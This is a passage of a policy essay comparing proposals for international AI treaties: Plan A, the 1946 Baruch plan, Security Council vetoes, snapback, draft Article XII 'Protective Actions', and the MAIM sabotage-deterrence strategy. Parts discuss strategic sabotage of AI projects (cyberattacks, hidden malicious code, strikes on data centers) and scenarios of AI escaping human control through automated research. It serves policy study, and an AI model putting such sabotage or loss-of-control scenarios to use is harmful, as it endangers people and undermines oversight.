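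### What Plan A leaves to bargaining

Plan A describes in detail how to make computing power visible to governments, but has much less on how those governments would settle disagreements. This is the first objection in the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which illustrates it with an episode from the scenario.

In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI models that keep learning after their release. Such models would be very valuable, but they might acquire abilities that nobody had tested. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, and the two bargain, threaten and shout until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, the scenario predicts bans on practices that "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider unsafe.

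The critic argues that governments settle disputes this way when they have no treaty. An agreement should narrow the range of outcomes, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are supposed to do. Governments would also hesitate to sign a deal that let each side disable the other's chips but had no procedure to try first. The critic doubts that the missing rules are an oversight, because a procedure that suited the United States would probably not suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

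One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought its choice was best. The author invited the critic to propose something better, said the team might work on it later, and argued that even a loosely structured deal would be better than none. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself make governments less likely to sign. The critic said officials in Beijing and Washington would be asked to put their economies at a rival's mercy, and would worry that the rival might use its power in a quarrel unrelated to AI safety.

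The reply is reasonable as a comparison with the present, but the critic is right that a deal needs rules for disagreement, even if those rules don't resolve it. The MIRI agreement would also leave the United States and China to bargain, but it specifies what happens if they fail to agree. A developer could use the new learning method in a monitored training run only after the technical body had added it to the list of approved techniques, and either country could veto the addition. The method would stay off the list until both were satisfied, without their presidents having to argue it out. Plan A could adopt a similar rule for new training methods without creating a council or giving other countries a vote.

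Another reader worried that any group of governments and companies powerful enough to carry out such a plan would prefer a version that kept more power for itself. A Plan A author conceded that advanced AI tends to concentrate power, but thought several governments, some of them democracies, would be much less dangerous than one dictator. That is probably true, though the critic suspects China would resist any arrangement in which a group of democracies could outvote it.

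### Independent regulators in China

International rules depend on national officials to apply them. *A Narrow Path* proposes national regulators that are independent of political decision-making. They could stop training runs, revoke licenses, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies and auction their assets.

A red-team review, which looked for weaknesses in the plan, concluded that regulatory independence was unrealistic in China, where regulators face pressure from the central government, local officials and the companies those officials support. The reviewer imagined a regulator tolerating a little underreporting about one training run, then a misleading test result, until a company is close to superintelligence and the regulator is either unaware or complicit.

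The reviewer supported this with cases from other industries. China tried to set up an independent electricity regulator in the early 2000s, but political pressure limited its independence. During an air pollution campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by underreporting emissions and disabling monitors. They changed their behavior only after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. These cases are a warning about AI because local governments also value the investment and prestige that data centers bring. The cases don't show that Beijing would tolerate cheating on a treaty it considered vital to China's security.

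The reviewer suggested relying on competence, transparency and outside checks instead of independence. China regulates nuclear power this way. Its regulators belong to ministries that the Communist Party leads, but the IAEA also inspects some facilities. Greater central control might make local officials comply with the treaty, but the reviewer noted that it would not stop the national government from breaking it.

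Regulators' independence isn't secure in the United States either. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent of the president. A treaty that depended on independent national regulators could therefore weaken in both of the countries that matter most.

The 2025 drafts don't require national regulators to be independent, but they rely on national agencies to penalize banned research. Foreign inspectors could compensate for a weak agency at a large data center, where they would be present every day. They would find it much harder to notice that an agency had stopped investigating a politically favored research group.

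## Enforcing the treaty against a great power

Inspectors and votes can establish that a government has broken a treaty, but other governments then have to make it stop. According to OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US Energy Department history, the consultants of 1946 deliberately left enforcement out of their plan because they thought talk of penalties would suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added penalties, and his quarrel with Acheson and Lilienthal over them applies almost unchanged to AI.

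### Baruch's demand for punishment

In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch listed offenses for which the treaty should set penalties in advance, including possessing a bomb, separating bomb material without permission, seizing one of the Authority's plants and willfully obstructing its staff. He wanted punishment to be as immediate and certain as possible, and he suggested that individuals could also be tried, as Nazi leaders then were at Nuremberg.

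Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment, including its own. Baruch asked for an exception for atomic energy only: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

Baruch's main reason for denying violators a veto was speed. A government that seized a plant might need a year or less to make a bomb, and the Security Council could spend that time arguing. He also thought that no country would give up a winning weapon without a guarantee, and that earlier treaties had failed because they relied on promises alone. His speech left out a further reason. American officials expected any violator to be the Soviet Union or one of its allies, and Moscow had already used its veto often in the UN's first months.

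The demand reversed American policy. In 1945 the United States had itself wanted a veto on security matters, so that the UN could not send American troops to war without US consent. Baruch's delegation replied that countries would accept the atomic exception to the veto freely, by signing the treaty.

### Acheson's objection

Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues had unanimously opposed the penalties before the speech. Lilienthal conceded that the original plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson thought absolute security was impossible. The consultants assumed that a serious violation would probably mean war. One member of the group imagined a dictator sending soldiers to seize a plant. In that scenario, the other countries would have about a year before he had a bomb, and would attack him with conventional weapons, starting with the plant.

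Acheson explained his objection on 2 November 1946 to John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the UN. Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Acheson saying that no marshal or sheriff could enforce the law on countries, and that there was no such thing as an automatic sanction. He argued that the only violator that worried Americans was the Soviet Union, and that if it broke the treaty, the world would split into two blocs of roughly equal power and go to war, whatever the treaty said about voting. Acheson called the talk of enforcement "paper talk". He still wanted an enforcement system, but warned against relying on it too heavily.

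Some people had compared atomic control to the control of opium. Acheson answered that governments can punish opium smugglers, who are individuals, but that the violators of a disarmament treaty are the governments themselves.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, side with Acheson. They call the veto that Baruch fought over "probably strategically worthless", since the only real sanction was the threat of war. They are right about the military problem, because removing a veto doesn't shrink the other side's army. But a lawful vote might still have helped persuade undecided countries to join an embargo or a war.

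Members of Baruch's own team also doubted that Americans would fight. *Memorandum of Conversation*, Hancock's account of a discussion with Oppenheimer in April, records Oppenheimer's faith that the public would act quickly against a violator. But Hancock recalled that everyone had known about German and Japanese rearmament in the 1930s and done little about it. He thought an atomic attack on a country merely for breaking the rules would put a great strain on American consciences, and called this "the crux of the issue".

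### Gromyko's reply and a partial compromise

Gromyko's proposal treated violations as crimes against humanity but left each country to set the penalties in its domestic law. He refused to weaken the veto at all. In July he argued that the unity of the great powers was the basis of peace, and that abandoning it might be fatal. His government had an obvious interest in saying so, but Acheson's analysis gave the argument some force. If the great powers were so divided that they voted to punish one another, the vote would be a step toward the war the UN was meant to prevent.

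The dispute confused a veto over the Authority's daily work, such as inspections, with a veto over punishment. Records published by the United Nations (1946) include a Mexican amendment aimed at the first kind, which would have barred any government from vetoing the Authority's performance of its duties. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body make some decisions by majority vote. The two sides might have agreed to inspections without a veto and left punishment to the Security Council, but the Americans did not seriously explore the offer.

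Baruch's staff looked for a way around the Security Council. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a country's right to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". An American memorandum suggested that the atomic treaty could define "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for one. A version of this idea survived in the commission's recommendations, under which a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defense, according to the press report of the December vote reproduced by Columbia Journalism School. Acheson did not think the idea very important, but it is central to the 2025 AI drafts.

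### Referral to the Security Council

Later nuclear treaties kept the veto. Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a country's violation to the director general, who passes the report to the board. The board can call on the country to comply, cut off the agency's help and suspend the country's membership. For anything stronger, the board reports the country to the Security Council, where each permanent member can block action.

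Referral to the UN Security Council works when the permanent members agree. After the IAEA's board reported Iran in 2006, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions over the next four years. When the board reported Syria in 2011 for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007, Russia and China opposed action and the Council did nothing. If one of the five permanent members violated the treaty, referral would only publicize the violation.

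### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a clever answer to the veto. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. The Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231 therefore reversed the question on which the Security Council would vote:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Security Council that Iran has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
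2. The Security Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it adopts none, the old sanctions return automatically.

A veto would therefore bring the sanctions back, and neither Russia nor China could prevent that alone. Diplomats called the procedure snapback.

The first attempt to use snapback failed. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 but claimed in 2020 that it still had the right to trigger snapback. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members disagreed, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

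Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed, with nine against and two abstentions, so it would have failed even without a veto. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Russia, China and Iran called their return legally void, arguing that the Europeans had broken the deal's procedures. In October Iran declared that the deal's limits no longer bound it.

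An AI treaty could copy the voting rule by having members agree in advance on a set of trade penalties that would take effect unless the Security Council voted to suspend them. A permanent member could not then veto its own punishment. This would be close to what Baruch wanted but easier to accept, because each government would know the maximum penalty when it signed.

But snapback can't make anyone carry out the penalties. Russia and China could reject the restored sanctions on Iran, and many countries would find it much harder to stop trading with China or the United States than with Iran. Snapback is also slow. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, after the American withdrawal, but the Europeans didn't trigger snapback until a few weeks before their right to do so expired. Even the 30-day voting period could be too long for AI. In that time, a seized data center with 100,000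 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 130 times the drafts' limit on training.

### The airstrike controversy

Yudkowsky proposed a much faster remedy in his Time article of March 2023. He wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, governments should fear a war less than a violation of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to declare that preventing human extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

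Critics accused him of advocating violence, and some readers thought he wanted to use nuclear weapons against data centers. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes restrictions on AI, wrote in a June 2023 essay that people worried about AI were demanding extreme measures, including airstrikes and nuclear war. He argued that no speculative danger could justify so much physical destruction.

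Yudkowsky replied that he meant states using force to uphold an international agreement. He had not called for a nuclear first strike, and he opposed violence by individuals. He said he had written openly about airstrikes because all law ultimately depends on force, and he thought it dishonest to obscure this with vague language.

The clarification addresses the charge of encouraging vigilantes but not the main objection, which is that governments that bomb a nuclear power's data center risk nuclear war even if they use conventional bombs. Whether people think that risk is worth taking depends on how likely they think the data center is to produce something that kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree most about that likelihood.

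In that passage, he also didn't specify what standard of evidence a government would need before a strike, what steps it should try first, or who would judge afterwards whether the strike had been justified. The treaty in the book is meant to supply these details.

### What Article XII authorizes

Article XII of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website deals with "Protective Actions". A member state may take them when there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence in violation of its rules, or is about to. The permitted measures include:

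- cyberattacks that sabotage AI development;
- intercepting or seizing chips;
- military strikes on AI hardware;
- disabling other facilities that directly support the work.

The action must be necessary and proportionate, and governments should treat it as a last resort. They should normally try sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first, but may skip these steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". The acting state must limit harm to civilians wherever practical, and it may not use the action to change a regime or take territory. It must publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. The council reviews each action afterwards.

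Article XII of the draft treaty avoids the veto by letting a state strike without anyone's approval. Baruch's plan for atomic control also sought to avoid the veto, but he wanted the great powers to punish a violator together. Because one country can act while others hesitate, the draft is in some respects a stronger deterrent than Baruch's plan. But it lets the accuser decide whether there has been a violation. Under Baruch's plan, a separate body would have decided, which made his penalties a form of law.

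| | Who decides to act | Can a permanent member of the Security Council block action against itself? | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's plan | The Security Council | No | Whatever the treaty specified, up to war |
| IAEA referral | The Security Council | Yes | Sanctions or force |
| Iran deal's snapback | Any participant in the deal | No, its veto would restore the sanctions | Return of earlier sanctions |
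| Book treaty and MIRI agreement | Any member state | No | Military strikes |

The book treaty oddly requires a government to win a majority of the council before inspecting a suspicious building, but lets it bomb the building without a vote. A government that expected to lose the inspection vote might be tempted to go straight to sabotage.

The emergency exception could also cover most serious cases. Almost any open violation by a country with large data centers would be time-sensitive, since one seized site could exceed the training limit within hours. The treaty has a faster procedure for disputes that requires an accused government to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues keep these deadlines in their agreement and hope they are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before acting. But in five days, a data center with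 100,000 H100s could do about 20 times the computation that the drafts allow for a training run.

Holding a vote to block action, rather than to approve it, would reduce the risk of abuse without restoring the veto. The acting government could show its evidence to the council and go ahead unless, say, two-thirds of the members objected within 12 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar rule for challenge inspections. A government that couldn't wait 12 hours could still act first, but would have to explain why.

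### What the MIRI agreement changes

The MIRI agreement's Article XII is almost identical. It permits the same measures on the same evidence and contains the same promise not to retaliate. It mostly replaces "shall" with the present tense, so the book treaty's "shall not regard" a measured action as provocative becomes "do not regard". Diplomats often use "shall" to mark a binding duty, so a government might treat the newer wording as a weaker commitment, though the drafters may only have wanted a plainer style.

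The MIRI agreement's review process is clearly weaker than the book treaty's. The book treaty's council would report its findings to a conference of all members, while the MIRI agreement drops both the report and the conference. Because the MIRI agreement's council decides by consensus, the United States or China could attack a data center in another country and then block a finding that it had acted wrongly. If the two attacked a country together, that country would have nowhere within the agreement to appeal.

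Even if the council found an abuse, it would have few suitable penalties. Under both drafts it could order extra monitoring, demand that the offending state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against that state. Protective Actions make little sense as a punishment for an unjustified airstrike, since they may only be used to prevent superintelligence. Neither draft provides compensation for people whose property such an attack destroyed.

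Scher and colleagues acknowledge that arms control agreements usually leave the threat of force unspoken. They state it openly because they consider deterrence essential and because clear rules may prevent misuse. They also argue, correctly, that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires. But if governments would strike anyway in an extreme case, writing the threat into the treaty adds less deterrence than it seems to and makes the treaty much harder to sign. The American Senate would have to accept in writing that any member state might lawfully attack a data center in Virginia, and China's leaders would have to accept the same for one in Inner Mongolia.

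### Would the strikes be legal?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids countries from threatening or using force against one another. The two main exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense under Article 51. The drafts rely on self-defense and say that the speed and scale of the danger may require countries to act before superintelligence exists.

Lawyers disagree about how early self-defense can begin. On a strict reading of Article 51, a country may use force only after an armed attack has started. Many governments and scholars also accept force against an imminent attack. They often cite the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s that the need for self-defense must be instant and overwhelming and leave no time for deliberation. Far fewer accept preventive force against a danger that may develop later. A panel appointed by the UN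 Secretary-General concluded in 2004 that a country with good evidence of such a danger should take the matter to the Security Council.

Governments have reacted inconsistently to attacks on nuclear reactors. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defense, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Few governments protested when Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. In both cases, Israel could at least point to a hostile government and a known weapon. But an AI training run is not an attack on anyone, and the people running it may intend no harm.

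The drafts' low limits make it harder to justify an attack legally, because a more cautious limit makes any particular violation less likely to create an imminent danger. By 2025, companies had already trained dozens of models above the training limit without catastrophe. The book treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds the limit is trying to build superintelligence. That presumption may be sensible for inspectors, but it is poor evidence that an attack was necessary.

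Cyber sabotage would be easier to justify legally. Most lawyers would consider a cyberattack a use of force if it caused damage comparable to a bomb's. An attack that only interrupted a training run might not count as a use of force, though it could still violate the other country's sovereignty.

### Consent in advance

Members could argue that they had agreed to such attacks by signing. A country can lawfully invite foreign troops onto its territory, and some treaties give consent in advance. For example, the African Union's founding treaty lets the union's assembly authorize intervention in a member state to stop genocide and other grave crimes.

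Cyprus is a closer and more worrying example. Under a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's independence and constitution. If they couldn't act together, each reserved the right to act alone, but only to restore the arrangement. Turkey invoked this right when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by the Greek government, and its troops still occupy the north of the island. Article XII forbids permanent occupation, but the Cyprus treaty also limited the purpose of any action, and that limit did not prevent an occupation that has lasted more than fifty years.

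The Cyprus treaty doesn't settle the legal question either, because governments still dispute whether the "action" it allowed included force. Under Article 103, the Charter also takes priority over other treaties, so members could not use one to authorize a strike that would otherwise violate the Charter's ban on force. A country's consent would be most convincing if it still held at the time of the strike, but a government whose data center was about to be bombed would probably withdraw it.

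### Countries that never joined

Article XII also applies to countries outside the treaty, but treaties don't normally bind countries that haven't accepted them. If members bombed a data center in such a country, their promise to one another not to call it aggression would not bind that country. It could call the bombing an armed attack, defend itself under Article 51 of the UN Charter and ask its allies to help.

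The UN Security Council could realistically enforce the treaty against a small country, but any of the five permanent members would veto action against itself. The Council's binding decisions apply to every UN member, whether or not it has joined the treaty. The United States and China could ask the Council to declare unauthorized superintelligence projects a threat to peace and authorize force against them. Britain, France and Russia would have to agree or abstain. This authorization would be far more legitimate than a private agreement among the treaty's members.

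The drafters' strongest reply is moral. If a project really might kill everyone on earth, people in other countries have as much at stake as the citizens of the country running it, and it would be strange for the law to make them wait to act. Governments might eventually accept a new legal rule on that basis, but they would first have to believe in the danger. A country that stayed out of the treaty because it thought the danger imaginary would see only a group of powerful states bombing a competitor.

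### A violator with nuclear weapons

If the violator were Russia, China or the United States, the military problems would matter more than the legal ones. The promise not to retaliate is weakest in that case. A government that has already broken the treaty's central rule has little reason to keep its other promises. It could also deny that the attack was "measured" or that the evidence was credible, and the council's review would come too late to settle the argument.

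The public statement might be more useful. If American missiles were flying toward a Chinese data center, Chinese commanders would need to know quickly that the missiles were not aimed at China's nuclear forces. A statement identifying the target and when the attacks would end could reduce the chance of a catastrophic mistake, if the commanders believed it. However, the draft allows the attacker to delay publication for security reasons, so the statement might not be published until after the strike.

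A simple calculation shows when a threat to strike would be believable. Suppose a government estimates the chance *p* that a training run will kill everyone, the chance *q* that bombing the data center will start a nuclear war, and the fraction *f* of humanity that such a war would kill. If the bombing is certain to prevent the catastrophe, and the government counts only lives, it should attack when

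*p* > *q* × *f*.

If attacking a violator carries a 10% chance of nuclear war, and the war would kill half of humanity, the attack is justified only if the training run has more than a 5% chance of killing everyone. Hardly anyone would put the risk that high for a run just over the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A violator could therefore exceed the limit a little, see that nobody attacked, and go further the next time. By the time a run looked dangerous enough to justify risking nuclear war, the violator might already have copied the resulting weights to other sites.

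Governments differ most over *p*. Scher and colleagues want the threat of force to deter leaders who wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them. Such leaders would see the attacker's estimate as irrational, and might doubt that anyone would risk a nuclear war over it. To convince them, the attacker would have to show that it believed its estimate firmly enough to act on it. A treaty clause is modest evidence of that belief. Expensive preparations, such as moving its own data centers away from cities or spending heavily on verification, would be better evidence.

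Acheson's objection therefore still applies. Article XII could work against a weak country, and perhaps against a great power whose leaders were already worried about AI. Against a determined great power, it would permit other governments to start a fight they might not dare to start. They would be less likely to face that choice if they had ways to stop a data center without attacking it, such as the chip locks that need regular approval from several countries. Governments would probably respond to an early violation first with quiet cyber sabotage, which carries less risk of war and needs no treaty.

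## Threatened sabotage as an alternative to a treaty

The threat of sabotage might restrain AI development even if governments never agree on a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, built a strategy on this idea in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, "Superintelligence Strategy", argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. If every government expected this, none would make an open bid for superintelligence. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

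The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared launch its nuclear weapons because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, however, a government would strike before its rival's AI was finished, rather than retaliate after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

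### The case for MAIM

A government with the only superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system peacefully. They think the most likely way to gain a decisive lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs do AI research without people. The recursion could also produce an AI that nobody could control, so even allies would have reason to interfere.

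AI projects are also easy to damage now. The largest projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers that are too big and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful government could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

The paper describes an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers to wider hostilities. Starting with covert sabotage gives the other side a chance to back down. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, also lists harsher steps, which he considers much less likely. They include the assassination of leading researchers and a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country.

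Several measures are meant to keep the threat from causing a war. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to one another and discuss which kinds of AI development they would not tolerate. They would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid fortifying the sites and open them to inspection, so that a rival could check what was happening before it attacked. Delaney adds that a government that wanted MAIM to work should not give its AI projects the highest level of computer security, because a rival that can get in with a cyberattack has less need to use missiles.

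The argument assumes that a lead in AI would become a lead in power. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, question this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They note that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025, could probably steal American models, and could protect its nuclear forces well enough to strike back. A defender of MAIM answered in the comments that a few months might become an enormous gap once AIs were doing the research. If the defender is wrong, governments have less reason to sabotage a rival's project, but also less to fear from it.

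### A red line that rivals can see

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI agreement, tested the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. There must be a red line, an act that triggers a response. It must be clear, the other side must be able to see when someone crosses it, and nobody should be able to reach the forbidden result without crossing it. The government making the threat must seem able and willing to carry it out. The damage must outweigh what the violator hopes to gain, and the violator must care about losses at all.

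Hendrycks's example of a red line is a recursion, in which AIs fully automate AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about the latest point at which a government could react, since a company could switch AIs from ordinary programming to AI research with little warning, and the process might be over before anyone responded. Companies are also approaching full automation gradually, so a government could keep taking small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection and point out that a nuclear launch, by contrast, is unmistakable.

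Drawing the line earlier, at AI that would be capable of such research, has problems too, because developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do and often discover new abilities after training. A foreign intelligence agency would know even less.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it in talks, or with small attacks if talks failed.

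The power grid is a weak comparison because a rival gains little by causing a blackout in peacetime, while AI companies earn money from each step toward automated research. A blackout is also obvious to everyone. The reply about timing is better, but there may not be much time left to agree on a line. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

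Governments may also be unable to see what they need to deter. Wildeford and Delaney warn that developers might spread training across many sites or hide it underground, and that even when a project is open, outsiders may not be able to tell how dangerous its AI is. The MAIM paper predicts that the threat of attack will give governments enough leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a government would need inspections to see the activity it was threatening to punish. It could threaten unrelated targets to get inspections, but that would be blackmail, which governments tend to resist.

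Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies are already watching rival AI projects, and that poor visibility makes any race toward superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right about the race, but a government that can't see its rivals' projects well may attack too early, as three researchers at RAND warned, or too late. The risk of either mistake weakens the case for relying on threats.

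### Could sabotage stop a project?

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can return to an earlier copy if a cyberattack corrupts the model. Malware that destroys hardware would probably reach only part of it. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian enrichment centrifuges around 2010, which probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. An AI project's chips may be of different types and belong to different companies, and operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power. In strategy games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. These games show only what informed people expect an attack to do.

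Sabotage may have effects other than physical damage. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The American military might then hesitate to use the model, even if it worked perfectly.

A state that threatens a physical attack may not be willing to carry it out, since bombing a data center is not a normal response to a business activity like training an AI model. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but attitudes would have to change before a recursion began.

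In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND raised the more basic difficulty that a government threatened with sabotage has little reason to give in. If it gives in, it loses its AI program, whereas if it defies the threat, it loses the program only if the sabotage succeeds. Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion, and fears that governments would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI to make defiance worse than giving in. Such threats are more likely to lead to war.

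Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would be delayed because it would have to spend some of its research money on defenses, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid attack. If it fortified its sites and refused to talk, other governments would at least have some warning of its intentions.

A better answer to the RAND objection is that giving in would be worthwhile if the rival also stopped developing superintelligence, since each government would then be safe from the other's. But each would need to know that the other had stopped, and sabotage gives them no way to find out.

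Delaney estimated a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but even putting each step at 80% would give only 51%.

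Two RAND proposals aim to make attacks less tempting instead of making threats of attack more credible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that the country could ride out a crisis without rushing to attack. This is nearly the opposite of leaving data centers exposed. It should make a sudden war less likely, but it would do little to slow AI development.

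### MIRI's comparison of sabotage with a halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's research agenda of May 2025, compares four possible futures. In "Threat of Sabotage", governments slow one another's AI development by threatening to interfere with it. In "Off Switch and Halt", they first build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use them. The table shows how MIRI's team rates these two futures.

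| | Off Switch and Halt | Threat of Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of losing control of AI | Low | Medium |
| Risk of misuse | Low | Low |
| Risk of war | Low | High |
| Risk of permanent bad government or values | Medium | Medium |
| Main advantages | Careful development, international legitimacy, slower disruption of society | Slower AI development, little cooperation needed |
| Main drawbacks | Hard to carry out, incomplete as a strategy, delays AI's benefits | May not be stable, could escalate |

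These ratings are the judgments of a team that already favored a halt. The low rating for risk of war also assumes that the halt works. If a great power broke it, other governments would have to decide whether to launch military strikes, a choice that the MIRI agreement would later write into a treaty.

The agenda identifies a practical problem specific to sabotage. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt the work. This might be possible while frontier training needs thousands of advanced chips, because governments can disrupt a large data center in ways terrorists can't, such as by cutting off its supplies. But computer security weak enough to let in Chinese intelligence may also let in a skilled criminal group. MIRI's team therefore asks how governments could move from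 sabotage to a verified agreement, and suggests looking at promises of non-aggression and ways to share AI's benefits.

### Data centers within a rival's reach

Plan A includes a treaty with inspections, but its final guarantee is each side's ability to destroy the other's chips. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes it as a version of MAIM.

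Plan A needs the guarantee because it would let companies keep building data centers during the slowdown. If the deal then collapsed, they could race to superintelligence with far more chips than they had at the start. In Kokotajlo's example, superintelligence is a year away when the deal is signed in 2029, but might be only a month away by 2033. Plan A therefore calls for destroying the chips added since the deal was signed if the deal fails, which would return both countries to roughly where they began.

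In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this and recommends using both. American chips would need a regular code from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. In case someone found a way around the codes, the United States would also put its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in a country such as Canada. Each government could then send troops to seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips before the troops arrived.

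He contrasts this with Chinese missiles hitting data centers in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, which could easily start a world war. If the two governments destroyed each other's foreign data centers, both would lose a great deal of money, but few people would have to die. He hopes this option would give them an "off-ramp" from a war. The financial loss is deliberate, because the designers don't want governments to destroy chips over a tariff.

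The 1946 siting rule also relied on geography to keep countries in balance. If one country had seized plants and armed itself, others could have done the same. Under Plan A, the balance would come from everyone losing their chips, and governments might have only days to act, rather than the year the consultants expected.

The host countries have their own interests. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticizes Plan A's designers for treating Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as sovereign countries. Kokotajlo says other countries could take their place, and expects many to volunteer. Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might get money, a share of the data centers and a view of what was being done in them. This is plausible, but Kokotajlo also acknowledges that a host could destroy the chips itself. He thinks disputes over who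 may destroy what could make the negotiations fail.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, thinks this arrangement would probably fail when it was needed, and that the world might then be worse off than if it had never tried Plan A. His essay *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the new chips to flammable buildings that a city puts up while it holds back a fire. If the fire gets in, the buildings will make it spread much faster.

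The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as many chips would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If computing power has grown by a factor of *C* since the pause began, the speed-up is therefore

5 raised to the power log₁₀ *C*.

In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The table shows the result for an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

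| Deal fails in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

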